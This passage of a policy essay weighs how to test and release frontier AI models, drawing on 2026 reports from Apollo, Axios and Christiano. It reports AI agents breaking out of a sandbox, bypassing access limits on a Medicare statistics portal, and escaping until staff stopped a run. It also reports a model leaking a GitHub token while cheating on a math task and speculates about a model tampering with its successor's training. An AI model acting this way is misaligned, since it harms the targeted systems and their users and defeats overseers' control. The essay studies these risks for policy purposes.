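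Tests shortly before release come too late for this kind of harm. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing the final version of a model couldn't have caught the break-in, which happened much earlier in development. Apollo wants outside evaluators to have the same access as employees. It has an interest in this conclusion, because OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* lists Apollo as one of four organizations that now assess OpenAI from inside. Still, the timing of the break-in supports the argument.

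Detection can be fast, as it was in September, or slow. In June, an agent bypassed restrictions on an Australian Medicare statistics portal, and according to TechSpot the authorities heard about it only in September. OpenAI says it found no evidence that the agent accessed individual patient records. Apollo also suggests that a misaligned model could tamper with its successor's training, which might go unnoticed until the successor was in use.

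A holdout could reveal a chatbot's slow effects on its own users, such as emotional dependence. It wouldn't measure the harm from an agent breaking into a system and stealing data, because the victims may not be users, and people kept on the older chatbot are no safer from the theft.

Some of the damage so far has been repairable. One internal model published a researcher's access token for the code-sharing site GitHub while trying to cheat on a mathematics task. A company can cancel a token, though it can't take back anything people copied while the token worked. The larger worry is a failure that leaves nobody able to repair the damage.

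### Is it safe to learn from each release?

Supporters of gradual deployment argue that because no test can reveal everything a model will do, developers should release models in modest steps. This gives everyone else time to adapt and lets developers find faults while they are still small. For example, the public quickly complained about the GPT-4o update. In a statement that Reece quotes, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman extend the idea to far more capable systems. They propose limits on how much smarter than people AI may become, and say these limits could change as confidence in safety grows.

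Gradual deployment works best for faults that users can see and companies can reverse. The break-in happened in a sandbox, so a slower public release wouldn't have prevented it. Lessons from one model may also not apply to the next, for the same reason OpenAI gives for why safety cases are hard to write. Gradual deployment is a sound way to improve a chatbot's tone and reliability, but it is much weaker protection against a model whose first serious failure could be large.

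In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) put less weight on the release decision. They expect AI capabilities to keep improving quickly, but think the pace of AI's effects will depend more on human and organizational change. They want institutional reform and call societal resilience the most neglected defense. Resilience has an advantage over any launch gate because strong security helps protect a hospital or bank against every model, including those from developers with no gate. The July case offers some support for this view. In *AISN #78*, Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) report that Hugging Face announced it had detected an autonomous cyberattack, days before OpenAI revealed that its own models were responsible.

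Still, Hugging Face, a technology company with skilled engineers, detected the attack after the agents had got in. Most organizations would do worse. Institutions also take years to change, while developers train new models within months. Resilience would reduce the damage from failures like July's, but it can't replace controls at the companies whose models cause them.

Others think there may be no safe way to trial the most capable systems. Paul Christiano, who led alignment work at OpenAI and joined its nonprofit board in September 2026, is close to this view. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (Christiano, 2026), he sees a meaningful risk that a rapid acceleration in AI capabilities will lead to "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control" in the very near term. In an interview introduced by Patel (2026) in *Paul Christiano*, Christiano argues that even a system trained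 entirely inside a data center could have abilities that leave people very little chance of controlling it.

If that is right, a ramp-up no longer limits the damage, because a system that escapes control during a small trial may do as much harm as one that escapes after a full release. Repeated trials also increase the risk. If each of 50 independent trials has a 1 percent chance of an irreversible failure, the chance of at least one such failure is about 40 percent.

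The conclusion depends on how likely such a failure is, and nobody can measure that directly. Christiano calls his own forecast of when AI will fully automate AI research "extremely uncertain", and it ranges from several months to several years. Staff stopped the run within hours in the September escape, but repairable failures by weaker models are poor evidence about stronger ones. Christiano thinks developers should pause progress on algorithms until they can secure their models and research secrets. He joined the board committee that oversees safety at OpenAI because he believes the company could significantly reduce the risk.

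Axios (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release*, reports that many employees at the two companies no longer believe their strongest internal models can be released safely. Those models are far more powerful than the public ones and have been hard to contain or control in internal tests. The employees' view deserves weight because they have seen behavior that outsiders haven't. But some think the problem is fixable and others think training should stop, and a news report can't show how representative they are.

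Staff are also debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. This would prevent misuse by the public but leave most of the danger from the model's own behavior. Anthropic acknowledged to Axios that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe. Staff would still give the model access to source code and infrastructure, and could use it to build its successor. Fewer outsiders would be able to notice a problem, unless the company let independent assessors in.
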